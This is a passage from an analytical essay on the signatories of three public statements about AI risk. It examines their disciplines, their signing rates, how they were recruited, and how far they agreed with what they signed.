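The counts for the three statements can't be added because many people signed more than one. Six of the ten scientists in the 2015 letter's early group also signed the extinction statement: Rees, Tegmark, Aguirre, Greene, Krakovna and Brynjolfsson. Hawking, another of the ten, died in 2018, before the extinction statement came out.

The two statements from 2023 also share signatories. Of the 18 people with physics or astronomy titles on the extinction statement, at least five are also on the early copy of the pause letter: Natarajan, Berndt Mueller, Christopher McKee, James Crutchfield and Christoph Weniger. So are at least five of the seven mathematicians and statisticians. The true counts may be higher, because the early copy lists only about one in thirty of the people who eventually signed the pause letter.

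Someone who signed more than one statement may also be classified differently on each. Greene is listed as an associate professor of psychology in 2015 but only as a Harvard professor on the two later lists. On the pause letter, Cederwall and Neuneck gave their field as physics and Simon Goldstein gave his as philosophy, but none of the three gave that information on the extinction statement. Matching names across the lists would be an easy way to fill in some of the missing fields, but only for people who signed more than one list.

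### What is known, estimated and unknown

In the table, "published" means that the host or AI Magazine released the figure. The hand counts use the strict rule.

| Statement | Published | Hand count of scientists outside machine learning | Estimate | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement | The fields represented, without numbers | 90 of 689 visible names | About 134 of the 689, once academics with no field given are included | The fields of 74 academics, and how many names the page did not show |
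| 2015 letter | 11,251 signatures, and twenty kinds of signatory without numbers | 10 of the first 112 | None, because the early signatories are too unlike the rest | The fields of about 11,000 people |
| Pause letter | 31,810 signatures, including over 1,500 professors and over 1,800 chief executives by the end of March 2023 | 39 of about 230 early names | Between 370 and 900 of the 1,500 professors | The professors' actual fields, and the number of scientists who are not professors |

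## Do the counts show which disciplines are most worried?

The counts do not show which disciplines are most worried about AI. A field can supply many signatories simply because it is large, or because the organisers happened to know people in it. A rough formula separates these influences:

Signatories = people in the field × share who hear of the statement × share of those who sign

Dividing the number of signatories by the number of people in the field gives a signing rate, which accounts for the field's size. But the rate still depends on how many people heard of the statement as well as how willing they were to sign it, and only their willingness has much to do with worry.

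The same published list could come from a field that seems fairly indifferent or one that seems alarmed, depending on how many people the organisers reached. Suppose 11 people sign from a field of 16,400, or about 7 in every 10,000. If the organisers reached 164 people in the field, 7 per cent of them signed. If they reached only 16, more than two thirds did.

### Two older petitions

The Oregon Petition on climate change is a well-known example of a large signature count without a denominator. Arthur Robinson, a chemist, circulated it in 1998 and again in 2007, and it gathered 31,487 names. It urged the US government to reject the Kyoto agreement on greenhouse gases and said there was no convincing evidence that these gases would cause catastrophic heating.

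At a press briefing in 2008, a reporter asked Robinson whether any climatologists had signed. He said that 40 had, according to Science News' *When Is a Consensus on Climate Not a Consensus?*, along with about 5,690 people trained as physicists, 4,800 as chemists and 9,900 in engineering or general science. Engineers may be more likely than climatologists to doubt climate change, but these counts can't show that, because there are far more engineers than climatologists.

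Skeptical Science's *The tricks employed by the flawed OISM Petition Project to cast doubt* compares the total number of signatures with the 10.6 million Americans who had earned a qualifying degree since 1970, which gives a signing rate of about 0.3 per cent. A Scholars and Rogues blog post, *Federal employment data also shows OISM's climate change-denying Petition Project* (2015), used official employment figures to calculate rates by field. The rate was 14.09 per cent for physicists and 3.64 per cent for chemists, which made physicists seem unusually sceptical about climate change.

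Much of that gap arose because the first calculation left out physics professors, whom the employment figures list as teachers. Adding 14,160 of them nearly doubled the number of physicists and cut their signing rate to 7.64 per cent. The same correction lowered the chemists' rate only from 3.64 to 2.91 per cent. Even the corrected rate for physicists is probably too high, because the petition sorted people by their degrees while the employment figures sort them by their jobs. An engineer with a physics degree would count as a physicist among the signatories but not in the employment figures.

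A better denominator would be the number of people who received the petition. Whittenberger points out in *Misleading by Petition* that Robinson didn't report how many cards he mailed or how many recipients wrote back to disagree. Robinson also asked recipients to pass the petition on to colleagues, so he may not have known how many people saw it.

According to a Nature report quoted in a reader's comment under the Skeptical Science article, Robinson refused to say how many cards were sent because opponents would claim that everyone who hadn't signed was against him. The refusal served his interests, but he had a point, since many recipients probably threw the card away without forming a view. Studies of climate scientists provide the evidence that they overwhelmingly reject the petition's claims, and the petition's low signing rate adds little to it.

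The National Center for Science Education, an American nonprofit that defends the teaching of evolution, found a cleverer way to use signatures. Creationist groups had circulated lists of scientists who doubted evolution. The Center replied with Project Steve, a statement supporting evolution that could be signed only by scientists called Steve or a variant such as Stephanie or Esteban. About 1 per cent of Americans have such a name, so each signature stands for roughly 100 scientists. The list reached 1,500 names in February 2025, and the Center infers in *Project Steve* (2025) that at least 150,000 scientists would endorse the statement.

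The method works because being called Steve has almost nothing to do with a person's opinion of evolution, but the result is still approximate. *Project Steve Frequently Asked Questions*, from the National Center for Science Education, puts the share of qualifying names at 1.6 per cent for men and 0.4 per cent for women. If seven in ten scientists were men, the overall share would be 1.24 per cent, and 1,500 Steves would represent about 121,000 scientists.

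The Center says "at least" because it first circulated the statement quietly to a limited number of people, so many willing Steves never saw it. Project Steve therefore gives a minimum number of supporters, not a percentage. It doesn't rank disciplines either. In 2006, 54 per cent of the Steves worked in biology, but that could be because biologists care more about how schools teach evolution or because the Center knew more biologists.

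### Signing rates for physics, philosophy and chemistry

Dividing the number of signatories in each discipline by the number of college and university teachers in that subject gives a rough signing rate for the extinction statement. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Postsecondary Teachers* gives the number of teachers for 2025, but only for the United States. Seven of the 18 physicists and astronomers who signed work elsewhere, as do ten of the 23 philosophers and the only chemist. Including them would overstate the rate for physics by 64 per cent and the rate for philosophy by 77 per cent, so the table uses only signatories at American institutions.

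| Field | Signatories worldwide | Signatories at US institutions | US teachers in the subject | US signatories per 10,000 teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics and astronomy | 18 | 11 | 16,400 (physics) | 6.7 |
| Philosophy | 23 | 13 | 26,800 (philosophy and religion) | 4.9 |
| Chemistry | 1 | 0 | 24,900 | 0 |

More philosophers than physicists signed, both worldwide and in the United States, but physicists signed at a higher rate relative to the size of their field. Adjusting for field size makes an even larger difference for biology and medicine, which also have more signatories than physics. American colleges employ about 340,000 teachers of biology and health subjects, so even if all 23 biologists and doctors on the list worked in the United States, their rate would be 0.7 signatories per 10,000 teachers, a tenth of the rate for physics.

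However, the order of physics and philosophy could easily reverse again, because the Bureau counts philosophers together with people who teach religion and theology. If fewer than about 72 per cent of that group teach philosophy, philosophers have a higher rate than physicists. If half do, the philosophers' rate is 9.7 per 10,000. If we keep the whole group and add Laurie Zoloth of Chicago, the one American signatory whose title is in religion, the rate rises only from 4.9 to 5.2.

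The philosophers' rate also depends on which year's employment estimate is used. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* estimates that there were 20,320 philosophy and religion teachers in the month the statement came out, which would make the rate 6.4, almost the same as for physics. The 2023 estimate leaves out self-employed people, and the number of philosophy teachers is unlikely to have grown by a third in two years, so the two years' estimates are probably not comparable.

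The rate for physics has the same problem that distorted the Oregon Petition's rates, because many physicists who could have signed work in laboratories and companies. Scholars and Rogues counted about 31,000 American physicists, including professors, roughly a decade before the statement. Using that count lowers the rate for physics to 3.6 per 10,000, below the 4.9 for philosophy.

Adjusting for retired people shifts the comparison in the opposite direction. Employment figures exclude them, but three of the 13 American philosophers and one of the 11 physicists are listed as retired or emeritus. Without these four, the rates are 6.1 for physics and 3.7 for philosophy.

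The ranking depends on too few people to be reliable, whichever denominator is used. Five more signatures from American philosophers would have closed the gap in the table. The difference between physics and chemistry looks more reliable, since about 17 American chemists would have signed at the physicists' rate. A few chemists might be among the academics whose titles give no field, but probably not 17. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance if each scientist had decided independently whether to sign, but scientists who hear about a statement from one another don't sign independently.

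### Who heard about the statements?

The order of the names on the extinction statement suggests that news of it spread through particular fields. In the October 2024 copy of the Center for AI Safety's list, 16 of the 18 physicists and astronomers appear within a stretch of 37 names, between Priyamvada Natarajan of Yale and Jared Rice of Southwestern Adventist University. If the 18 were scattered at random among the 689 names, a stretch of that length would contain about one of them.

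Other fields also form runs. Seventeen of the 23 philosophers appear within about 80 names, where a random order would put about three. Seven psychologists and neuroscientists appear within 14 names. Five people from Duke University appear within 11 names, near a group of biomedical researchers. One of them, the physicist Berndt Mueller, is listed far from the main run of physicists, so he may have heard about the statement from colleagues at Duke.

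The simplest explanation for the cluster of physicists is that someone emailed a group of them, or a few signed and told their friends, and the Center added the names in batches. The list doesn't prove this, because the Center clearly put some of its most famous signatories at the top and may have grouped other names by subject. Grouping by subject wouldn't explain why staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind appear among the physicists, but the Center could have mixed them in to vary the list.

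A record of whom the Center invited would help settle the question, though it wouldn't include everyone who had the chance to sign, because people forward emails and anyone can sign through a form on the Center's page. Still, the launch list had over 350 names, so hundreds of people must have heard about the statement before the public did.

If the runs come from recruitment, the signing rates are even less informative than they look. Sixteen physicists who signed after two or three group emails are weaker evidence about physicists in general than 16 who each found the statement on their own. The lack of American chemists might only mean that nobody who could contact many chemists took an interest in the statement.

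The evidence about recruitment is more direct for the pause letter. Before publishing it, the Future of Life Institute approached hundreds of people, whom Struckman and Kupiec describe as top researchers and industry participants in the field. The early list would therefore have contained many AI researchers even if other scientists had been just as willing to sign.

The institute's connections may also explain why so many physicists signed its letters, since two of its co-founders, Tegmark and Aguirre, are physicists. Physicists and astronomers far outnumber biologists and doctors among the early names on both letters, but biologists and doctors outnumber them on the Center's extinction statement, published two months after the pause letter.

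The difference is more likely to come from the two organisations reaching different people than from biologists becoming so much more worried about AI in two months. The extinction statement's mention of pandemics may have attracted some medical scientists, but few of those who signed work on infectious disease. The comparison is imperfect, since the early names on the pause letter are a small part of that list and several biologists appear further down.

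### Newspaper articles in Sweden

Researchers can compare disciplines using newspaper articles, without relying on a campaign's mailing list. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied opinion pieces about AI in leading Swedish newspapers. They found 318 articles published between January 2000 and October 2023 that mentioned AI, and kept the 74 that were really about it.

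Three academics, from economics, computer science and political science, divided up the articles and sorted them by their main argument. Short-term risk meant concrete present problems, such as racial bias in police facial recognition systems. Long-term risk meant hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence. The academics put 31 articles in the short-term group and 11 in the long-term group, and judged that risk was not a central argument in the other 32.

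Academics wrote eight of the 11 articles about long-term risk and co-wrote two more with people from industry. The table shows the study's breakdown of academic authors by discipline, for disciplines with at least five entries.

| Discipline | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 0 | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| Social science | 0 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Economics | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
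| Mathematics | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Philosophy | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Business administration | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The entries for all disciplines add up to 53, but academics wrote or co-wrote only 35 of the articles. The study therefore seems to count each author separately, so one article with several authors could account for much of a discipline's total.

These figures improve on a list of signatories because they also include people who wrote about AI without raising long-term risk. Each discipline's count can therefore be compared with its total number of entries on AI. Long-term risk accounts for four of the five entries in mathematics, three of the five in philosophy and half of those in economics, but none of the 15 in computer science.

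The sample is too small to support a ranking, though. Bruinsma and colleagues note that one person wrote all four of the articles about long-term risk by Swedish mathematicians. They don't name the author, but it may well be Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics who signed the extinction statement. They describe him as a leading scholar in the debate.

Sorting the articles also required judgement, because the researchers say short-term and long-term risk were hard to define strictly. The coders divided up the articles, so the results depend on three people applying the categories in the same way. One of the researchers, Moa Johansson, had co-written two of the articles, including one whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", and the other coders handled both.

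Newspaper editors also choose which articles to print, and they may prefer authors they already know. An economist who worries about extinction but never writes for newspapers doesn't appear in the study, just as a chemist whom nobody emailed doesn't appear on the extinction statement. This selection may help explain why computer science supplied none of the Swedish entries on long-term risk but, together with AI, nearly half the names on the extinction statement. The computer scientists who chose to write about AI for the general public aren't necessarily typical of their field, nor are those who chose to endorse a sentence about extinction.

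## Did the signatories believe what they signed?

Many signatories believed only part of what they signed. Interviews with early signatories of the pause letter suggest that they agreed AI development was moving too fast, but hardly any expected a pause, and most were worried about something other than human extinction. At least one person who signed the extinction statement doesn't think AI poses any risk of extinction, even though the statement is too short to leave much room for disagreement.

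### Asking the pause letter's early signatories

Struckman and Kupiec, then students at MIT, asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. In April and May 2023, they emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public. They also emailed nearly every early signatory connected to MIT, because messages from an MIT address were more likely to reach them. They sent 143 emails, and 37 people took part, 21 in interviews and the rest through online forms.

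The longer form had 20 questions. Some were open-ended, such as what made the person decide to sign, what outcome they had wanted, and what made them nervous about AI. Ten asked the person to rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement with a statement, for example that the letter reflected their own thoughts, that the signatories were largely unified, that a moratorium was necessary, or that one would happen.

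None of the questions on either form mentioned extinction. The closest was a statement that unintentionally misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend) was a greater concern than malicious use. Someone could agree with that while thinking of a biased hiring program. The study's findings about extinction therefore depend on the interviews and on what people chose to write in their answers to the open questions.

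Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge their study's "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". They sought out people who had signed the letter, so their findings don't cover those who read it and refused, though they did speak to one non-signatory, the former Microsoft executive Yu-Ting Kuo. They report their main findings in phrases such as "almost none" and "a large majority", without numbers.

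About three quarters of the 143 people emailed did not contribute. If "a large majority" meant 28 of the 37 who did, the true share among all 143 could be anywhere from 20 per cent, if everyone who stayed silent held the opposite view, to 94 per cent, if they all agreed. The real figure is presumably well inside that range, but it can't be determined from the 37 replies.

The timing may also have affected the answers. The interviews took place about a month after the letter was published, when critics were already attacking it as science fiction, so any signatory who felt embarrassed had some reason to stress more down-to-earth worries. Misquotation is less of a concern because the participants read and approved how the paper presented them.

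### Why sign a letter you disagree with?

None of the signatories who spoke to Struckman and Kupiec felt confident that a pause was realistic. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, said he didn't believe that anyone who signed "would actually expect a six-month pause". Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, who signed on the first day, told Murray (2023) that he doubted a real worldwide pause was possible but found the letter useful for raising awareness.

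People can sign a call for a pause because they want one, even if they don't expect it to happen. Several participants did want a pause, including Peter Reiner, a professor in the psychiatry department at the University of British Columbia, who called stepping back "a particularly wise decision". One anonymous respondent struggled to think of any time in history when a six-month cooling-off period would not have improved how people adopted a technology.

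Other participants objected to the letter itself. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi, a professor of computational engineering at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory admitted they had not read the whole letter.

These people signed because they hoped the letter would influence others. Some were thinking of the AI companies. Reiner thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious", since a firm that slows down alone risks falling behind its competitors. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, wanted to influence governments. He said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will."

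Many participants also wanted the public to pay attention. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement from many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Baeza-Yates thought it could have a public impact "given the main signatories". His signature therefore depended partly on who else had signed, so it is a poor independent check on their judgement.

### What were they worried about?

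Every signatory who contributed to the study thought that companies were developing AI too fast, and none wanted to leave its development entirely to the free market. They based these views on a shared complaint that engineers were releasing systems without understanding how they worked. Winfield called this "just bad engineering", and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said that civil engineers don't test a new kind of bridge by letting the public drive over it.

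Beyond that, the participants' worries varied widely. Most mentioned job losses. Others talked about propaganda, fraud, weapons, people becoming attached to chatbots, and the growing power of a few companies. Very few mentioned the environment.

A few participants shared the concern about extinction. But according to Struckman and Kupiec, a large majority did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario" in parts of the letter, as one anonymous signatory put it. Vardi told them that "Doomsday is not upon us", but added that he wasn't saying whether it was coming. According to MIT News's summary of a Wired article on the study, relatively few signatories were worried about AI "posing a looming threat to humanity".

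James Koppel, who has a doctorate in programming languages and trains software engineers, was one of the few signatories whose greatest worry about AI was extinction. He argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity, and he thought that any system more powerful than GPT-4 was unsafe to develop. He wanted much more than a six-month pause, so his signature understates his worry. Other signatories may have been less worried than the statement they signed.

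This does not show that most of the signatories dismissed extinction. The pause letter never mentions extinction, so a signatory who did not envision an apocalypse did not necessarily disagree with anything in it. Part of the mismatch is between the signatories' beliefs and the letter's reputation.

People can also take one danger seriously while worrying more about another. Barto talked to the students about propaganda and careless engineering, and Phillip Isola, who studies computer vision at MIT, was most worried about weapons. Both men signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. Even Vardi, who feared a wave of convincing phishing emails, raised the idea of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons.

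### Participants from outside machine learning

About a dozen of the people quoted in the study work outside machine learning, counting technology executives, software developers and specialists in robotics or other parts of computing. The table leaves out these groups and lists five academics from other fields. Barry Bentley is the hardest to classify because he teaches in a school of technology but trained in computational neuroscience and bioinformatics.

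| Participant | Field | Views reported by Struckman and Kupiec |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Reiner | Psychiatry and neuroethics, British Columbia | A pause would be wise. A few companies are gaining more power than most countries, and people may hand over ever more of their thinking to machines. |
| Steve Petersen | Philosophy, Niagara | AI could help with fusion energy and cancer, but computer scientists think too little about how people will use their work. |
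| Alejandro Bernardin | Computational biology, Santiago | One big company could end up with all the power, jobs and money. |
| John Edwards | Operations and information management, Aston | Disinformation could reach the point where people believe only what they hear face to face. |
| Barry Bentley | Technology, Cardiff | Nobody can scrutinise the internal reasoning of "black box" systems. |

Struckman and Kupiec don't quote any of the five saying they fear extinction. Petersen may well fear it, since he researches the risk from superintelligence and also signed the extinction statement.

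Five people's answers show almost nothing about their disciplines. Reiner, for example, is the only named participant from a psychiatry department. Even if he had been picked at random from all the psychiatrists who signed, most of them might agree with him, or only a small minority might.

The five are also not typical of their fields. Reiner belongs to a university centre for AI decision-making, Petersen writes about the ethics of AI, Bernardin and Bentley have backgrounds in computational biology, and Edwards specialises in information management. All of them had a professional reason to follow computing before the letter arrived. A psychiatrist who spends her days treating patients might have signed for different reasons or never heard of the letter.

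Max Tegmark, the best-known physicist on the list, is even less typical. He does think the current course of AI development carries a significant risk to humanity's existence, but he is also president of the institute that published the letter.

### How Bruce Schneier read the extinction statement

No comparable interviews exist for the extinction statement, but some of its signatories have explained themselves in public. One is Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert who lectures at Harvard. On 1 June 2023, two days after the statement came out, he wrote in his blog post *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction."

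He was surprised when The New York Times and the BBC reported that experts were warning of extinction, because he had not meant to say that. He had taken the statement to mean that AI belonged in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war, as something "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He thought spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". He conceded that he should have focused on the word "extinction" instead of the comparisons, and concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

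About a month earlier, Schneier had argued in a talk that misaligned incentives and hacking could have catastrophic consequences when combined with new technologies such as AI and synthetic biology. In the blog post, he added that people should worry about catastrophic risks from AI and robots because these systems act directly on the physical world. So he believed in catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of very large harm, but not in extinction risk. He signed the statement even though its wording covers only extinction risk.

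His post also endorsed an argument by Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan that most signatories think runaway AI is still some way off, and that more urgent harms deserve more weight. Most signatories could accept the first part without contradicting the statement, which gives no date. Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety, told reporters that nobody was saying ChatGPT posed such dangers, according to The Columbian. He compared the signatories to nuclear scientists in the 1930s, who urged caution before anyone had built a bomb.

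The Center for AI Safety's list of signatories includes Schneier, who has publicly denied that AI poses an extinction risk. Counting every signatory as a believer in that risk would wrongly include him.

One case doesn't show how common this is. Schneier admitted his mistake on his popular blog, but most people who misread a petition probably never mention it. Still, the statement is only 22 words long and "extinction" is the fifth, so it would be surprising if many signatories had missed it.

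### What other signatories of the extinction statement have said

Few of the physicists, biologists and climate scientists on the list have publicly explained why they signed. The closest example from climate science is Bill McKibben, a climate writer and campaigner rather than a scientist. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, asked him why he had signed when AI might draw attention away from the climate. McKibben replied that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and was "always hopeful that we might actually address one of these challenges in timely fashion".

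That answer is about the value of early warnings. It suggests McKibben took the danger seriously, but it doesn't show how likely he thought extinction was or whether he had formed his own view of the technology. A climate scientist could easily sign for the same reason, having seen what happens when governments wait for certainty.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who also signed, wrote in The Atlantic that same month about his fear of "counterfeit people", AI systems that can pass for human beings online. According to extracts in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called them the most dangerous artefacts in human history, capable of destroying economies and human freedom, and wanted governments to outlaw them. The collapse of civilisation would be a catastrophe, but people could survive it. Dennett was not explaining his signature in that article, and he may also have believed that AI could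 cause extinction. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that he signed because he had in mind a superintelligence escaping human control.

Even AI researchers had more than one danger in mind. Scott Niekum, who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, signed the statement and then spoke in a radio interview of threats ranging from near-term effects on minority populations to catastrophic outcomes in the longer term (Michigan Public, 2023).

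Some signatories meant exactly what they signed and were careful to add nothing to it. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the AI blogger Zvi called the statement "a very good sentence" that he had been happy to sign, and stressed that it was obviously not a call for a pause. He complained that critics had spent years using the pause letter to mock anyone worried about advanced AI, as though all such people had wanted a pause in 2023, when in his view most had not.

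### Is partial agreement still informative?

The Future of Life Institute has never claimed that the signatories of its pause letter agreed on everything. When some of them hedged their support in the first week, it replied: "Not all our signatories agree with us a hundred percent – that's OK." It thought full consensus on such difficult questions was impossible. It also told readers who considered human-level AI hype that this was fine, because existing systems could already cause harm.

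Signatories tended to see it the same way. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, told Struckman and Kupiec that nobody agrees with everything in a document like this and that "you weigh it up." He signed because, on average, the letter's sentiment matched his own. Science Surf's *Call for an AI moratorium* (2023) says that its writer also signed the letter, and adds in brackets that other people might have had other reasons.

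This is a reasonable defence. People rarely agree with everything in a party's manifesto, but their vote is still good evidence that they prefer that party. Similarly, a signature on the pause letter is fairly good evidence that the person thought AI development was going too fast, because all the study's participants shared that complaint and no other. It is much weaker evidence that they thought a pause would work, and weaker still that they feared extinction.

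However, people differ in how much agreement they need before they sign. Padhraic Smyth and Sameer Singh, both computer scientists at Irvine, told Murray that researchers did not understand the dangers of large language models well enough. Smyth signed the pause letter. Singh thought that the rapid spread of these models could have catastrophic consequences, but he didn't sign because he found too little in the letter about concrete dangers and practical plans. Vardi objected to nearly every line and signed anyway. Someone who looked only at the list of signatories would wrongly conclude that Vardi agreed with the letter more than Singh did.

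The defence is weaker for the extinction statement. The pause letter contains dozens of claims, questions and proposals, so a person can reject many of them and still support its general direction. The extinction statement is a single sentence about the need for the world to reduce the risk of extinction. Schneier agreed with a substantial part of it, that AI deserved as much attention as pandemics, but he rejected the extinction risk itself.

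## How much does the wording decide who signs?

Wording clearly mattered to some signatories. Sam Altman, who feared AI before either text appeared, criticised the pause letter but signed the extinction statement two months later. For most people who signed one statement but not another, the lists don't show whether they objected to the text, changed their minds or were never invited.

### Ten people on three lists

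The table follows ten well-known people across the three statements. The 2015 column uses the 86 prominent names on the web page for Russell and colleagues' letter. The pause column uses Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a blog's copy of the early names, which has 1,341 entries. The last column uses the 689 names on the October 2024 copy of the Center for AI Safety's page.

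"Declined" means the person publicly rejected or criticised the text and did not sign. "Not found" only means the name is missing from the copy. Both Future of Life Institute letters have thousands of further signatories, so a person marked "not found" could be among them.

| Person | 2015 letter | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook (now Meta) | Signed | Declined | Not found |
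| Demis Hassabis, head of DeepMind | Signed | Not found | Signed |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Not found | Declined | Signed |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | Signed | Not found | Signed |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX | Signed | Signed | Not found |
| Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple | Signed | Signed | Not found |
| Moshe Vardi, computer scientist | Signed | Signed | Signed |
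| Martin Rees, astronomer | Signed | Not found | Signed |
| Huw Price, philosopher | Signed | Signed | Signed |

Bengio, Vardi and Price signed all three statements, but signing doesn't mean full agreement. Vardi objected to almost every line of the pause letter. Rees and Price, the two scholars from outside AI, helped to found the same research centre on existential risk at Cambridge. Price is number 153 on the early copy of the pause letter, but Rees isn't on it. Rees may have disliked the idea of a pause, or he may have signed later or not at all for a mundane reason such as a missed email.

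Ten famous people are not a representative sample, so this section also compares the first 30 names on each of the two 2023 lists. Of the first 30 people on the pause letter, 17 also signed the extinction statement. Of the first 30 on the extinction statement, only Bengio and Stuart Russell appear on the early copy of the pause letter. Some of the other 28 may have signed the pause letter after the blogger copied it. But at least nine of the 30 helped found or run AI companies, and executives had an obvious reason to avoid a letter calling for a halt to their industry's largest training runs.

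The 13 people who signed the pause letter but not the extinction statement are more surprising, because the statement's signatories call for much less. The 13 include Musk, Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the physicist John Hopfield and the AI researcher Gary Marcus. But people could want a pause for reasons unrelated to extinction, so the two texts aren't a strong and a weak version of the same opinion.

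### Did they reject the claim, reject the demand or change their minds?

Someone who signed in 2015 but not in 2023 could have had any of three reasons related to their beliefs. They may have rejected a claim that the 2015 letter didn't make, such as that AI could cause extinction. They may have accepted the claim but rejected a new demand, such as a pause. Or they may have changed their mind about AI.

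LeCun best shows that a scientist can sign one statement and not another without changing his mind. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, an online guide, names him as a sceptic of existential risk who nevertheless agreed to the Asilomar Principles, a set of guidelines from a 2017 conference on AI. The 2015 letter recommends research and never mentions extinction, so a sceptic could comfortably sign it and still leave his name off the extinction statement, as LeCun did. His rejection of the pause letter is harder to interpret, because that letter added both claims and a demand.

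LeCun's employer could also have influenced his decision not to sign. The Center for AI Safety noted in its press release that leaders from Meta had not signed. But by October 2024 the list included a research scientist and a marketing director from Meta, so working there did not rule out signing.

Altman, who signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter, is the best example of how a statement's demand can affect who signs it. According to Meyer, he complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer noted that the extinction statement has even less nuance, but it doesn't mention a pause. Altman probably didn't become worried between March and May, since he had told an interviewer earlier in 2023 that the bad case was "lights-out for all of us" (Taylor, 2023, *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’*).

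Hassabis fits the same pattern, though there is no other evidence to go on. He signed the texts before and after the pause letter but not the letter itself, and he runs a laboratory that would have had to pause. The Decoder reported that three DeepMind researchers had signed the letter, so the company's staff were evidently able to. None of this shows what Hassabis himself thought of the demand.

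Bengio provides the clearest evidence of a change of mind, although his row in the table doesn't change and the lists alone would suggest that he was the one whose views had stayed the same. After signing the pause letter, he wrote that progress had accelerated unexpectedly and that his opinion had changed. "I probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago", he added, as quoted in Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*.

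Hinton didn't sign the pause letter in March 2023 because he still worked at Google and, according to Meyer, was holding back from criticising any company while he worked there. He left shortly before the extinction statement came out. His views may also have changed since 2015, but the missing signature isn't evidence that they did.

None of the three explanations is well supported in Musk's case. He had already signed a text with a stronger demand, and he has warned that AI might "go Terminator", so he presumably didn't find the extinction statement too alarming. Perhaps he didn't sign because nobody he trusted asked him to.

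### Why a short text attracts people who disagree

Every extra claim in a letter gives someone a reason not to sign. Suppose people sign only if they accept every claim, and 90 per cent of them accept each claim, independently of the others. Then 90 per cent could sign a statement with one claim, but only about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰) could sign one with ten.

Real people are more forgiving than this, and someone who accepts one claim about AI risk is likely to accept the next. Still, Dan Hendrycks kept the extinction statement short with this effect in mind. He told Fortune that "people might object to small details" in a longer one.

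Leaving out the policy demand affects who signs at least as much. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for decades, thought the pause letter asked for too little and wanted an indefinite halt. Altman was running one of the companies that Yudkowsky wanted to halt. Both men signed the extinction statement, which didn't require them to agree about a halt.

That makes the statement a good way to show that people in different factions share the worry, but readers can't tell from a physicist's signature whether he or she would support a ban, a research grant or nothing in particular. Meyer suspected that this was part of the statement's appeal to AI executives, who could advertise the power of their technology without limiting their own options.

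The extinction statement's supporters hold a wider range of opinions, but it has the fewest signatories of the three statements.

### The letter that denied the threat

On 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement, BCS, the British professional body for computing, began inviting people to sign a letter that opens "AI is not an existential threat to humanity". BCS's *The future of AI* reports that 1,374 people had signed by 14 July, roughly twice as many as are on the extinction statement.

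The rest of the letter predicts that AI will be a force for good "if we get critical decisions about its development and use right", and proposes that Britain help set professional standards, with a code of conduct and well-funded regulation. BCS's *Sign our open letter on the future of AI*, the page where people added their names, told them that by signing they agreed that "the UK can help lead and implement international standards". That explanation did not repeat the denial. A software engineer who cared about professional standards could easily have signed without thinking hard about extinction.

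Most of the signatories whose professions are known work in or around computing. An early version of the published list names 55 people, all of whom agreed to be listed, and its alphabetical part stops at E. About 20 of the 55 hold or once held academic posts, including Alan Bundy, a professor of automated reasoning at Edinburgh, and Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information at Oxford. About as many founded or run a company, charity or other organisation. The rest are mainly consultants, IT specialists and BCS volunteers. At least 11 of the 55 hold a post within BCS.

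None of the 55 has a title in a natural science, medicine, economics or psychology. BCS said its supporters came from academia, health, industry and professional bodies, and its announcement names someone from the Institute of Physics and Engineering in Medicine. Even so, the letter is mostly evidence about people in information technology. The BBC headline *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good* called them all experts, though the published names include a journalist who runs a think tank and a professor of immersive art.

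Rashik Parmar, the head of BCS, went further and said the letter showed that "the tech community" didn't believe in a nightmare ending. BCS has around 70,000 members, and at most 2 per cent of them signed. The rest may agree, disagree or not have read the letter. At least one fellow of BCS, the AI ethicist Nell Watson, signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement.

One name, Phil D Hall, appears on both the BCS letter and the pause letter, followed by the same fellowship each time. Hall is a technologist and company founder. If the two entries are the same man, as seems very likely, he endorsed a pause in March and denied an existential threat by July. BCS itself opposed a pause, arguing that some countries would ignore it and bad actors would gain. But its letter doesn't mention that opposition, and the pause letter doesn't mention extinction, so Hall could have agreed with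 everything in both.

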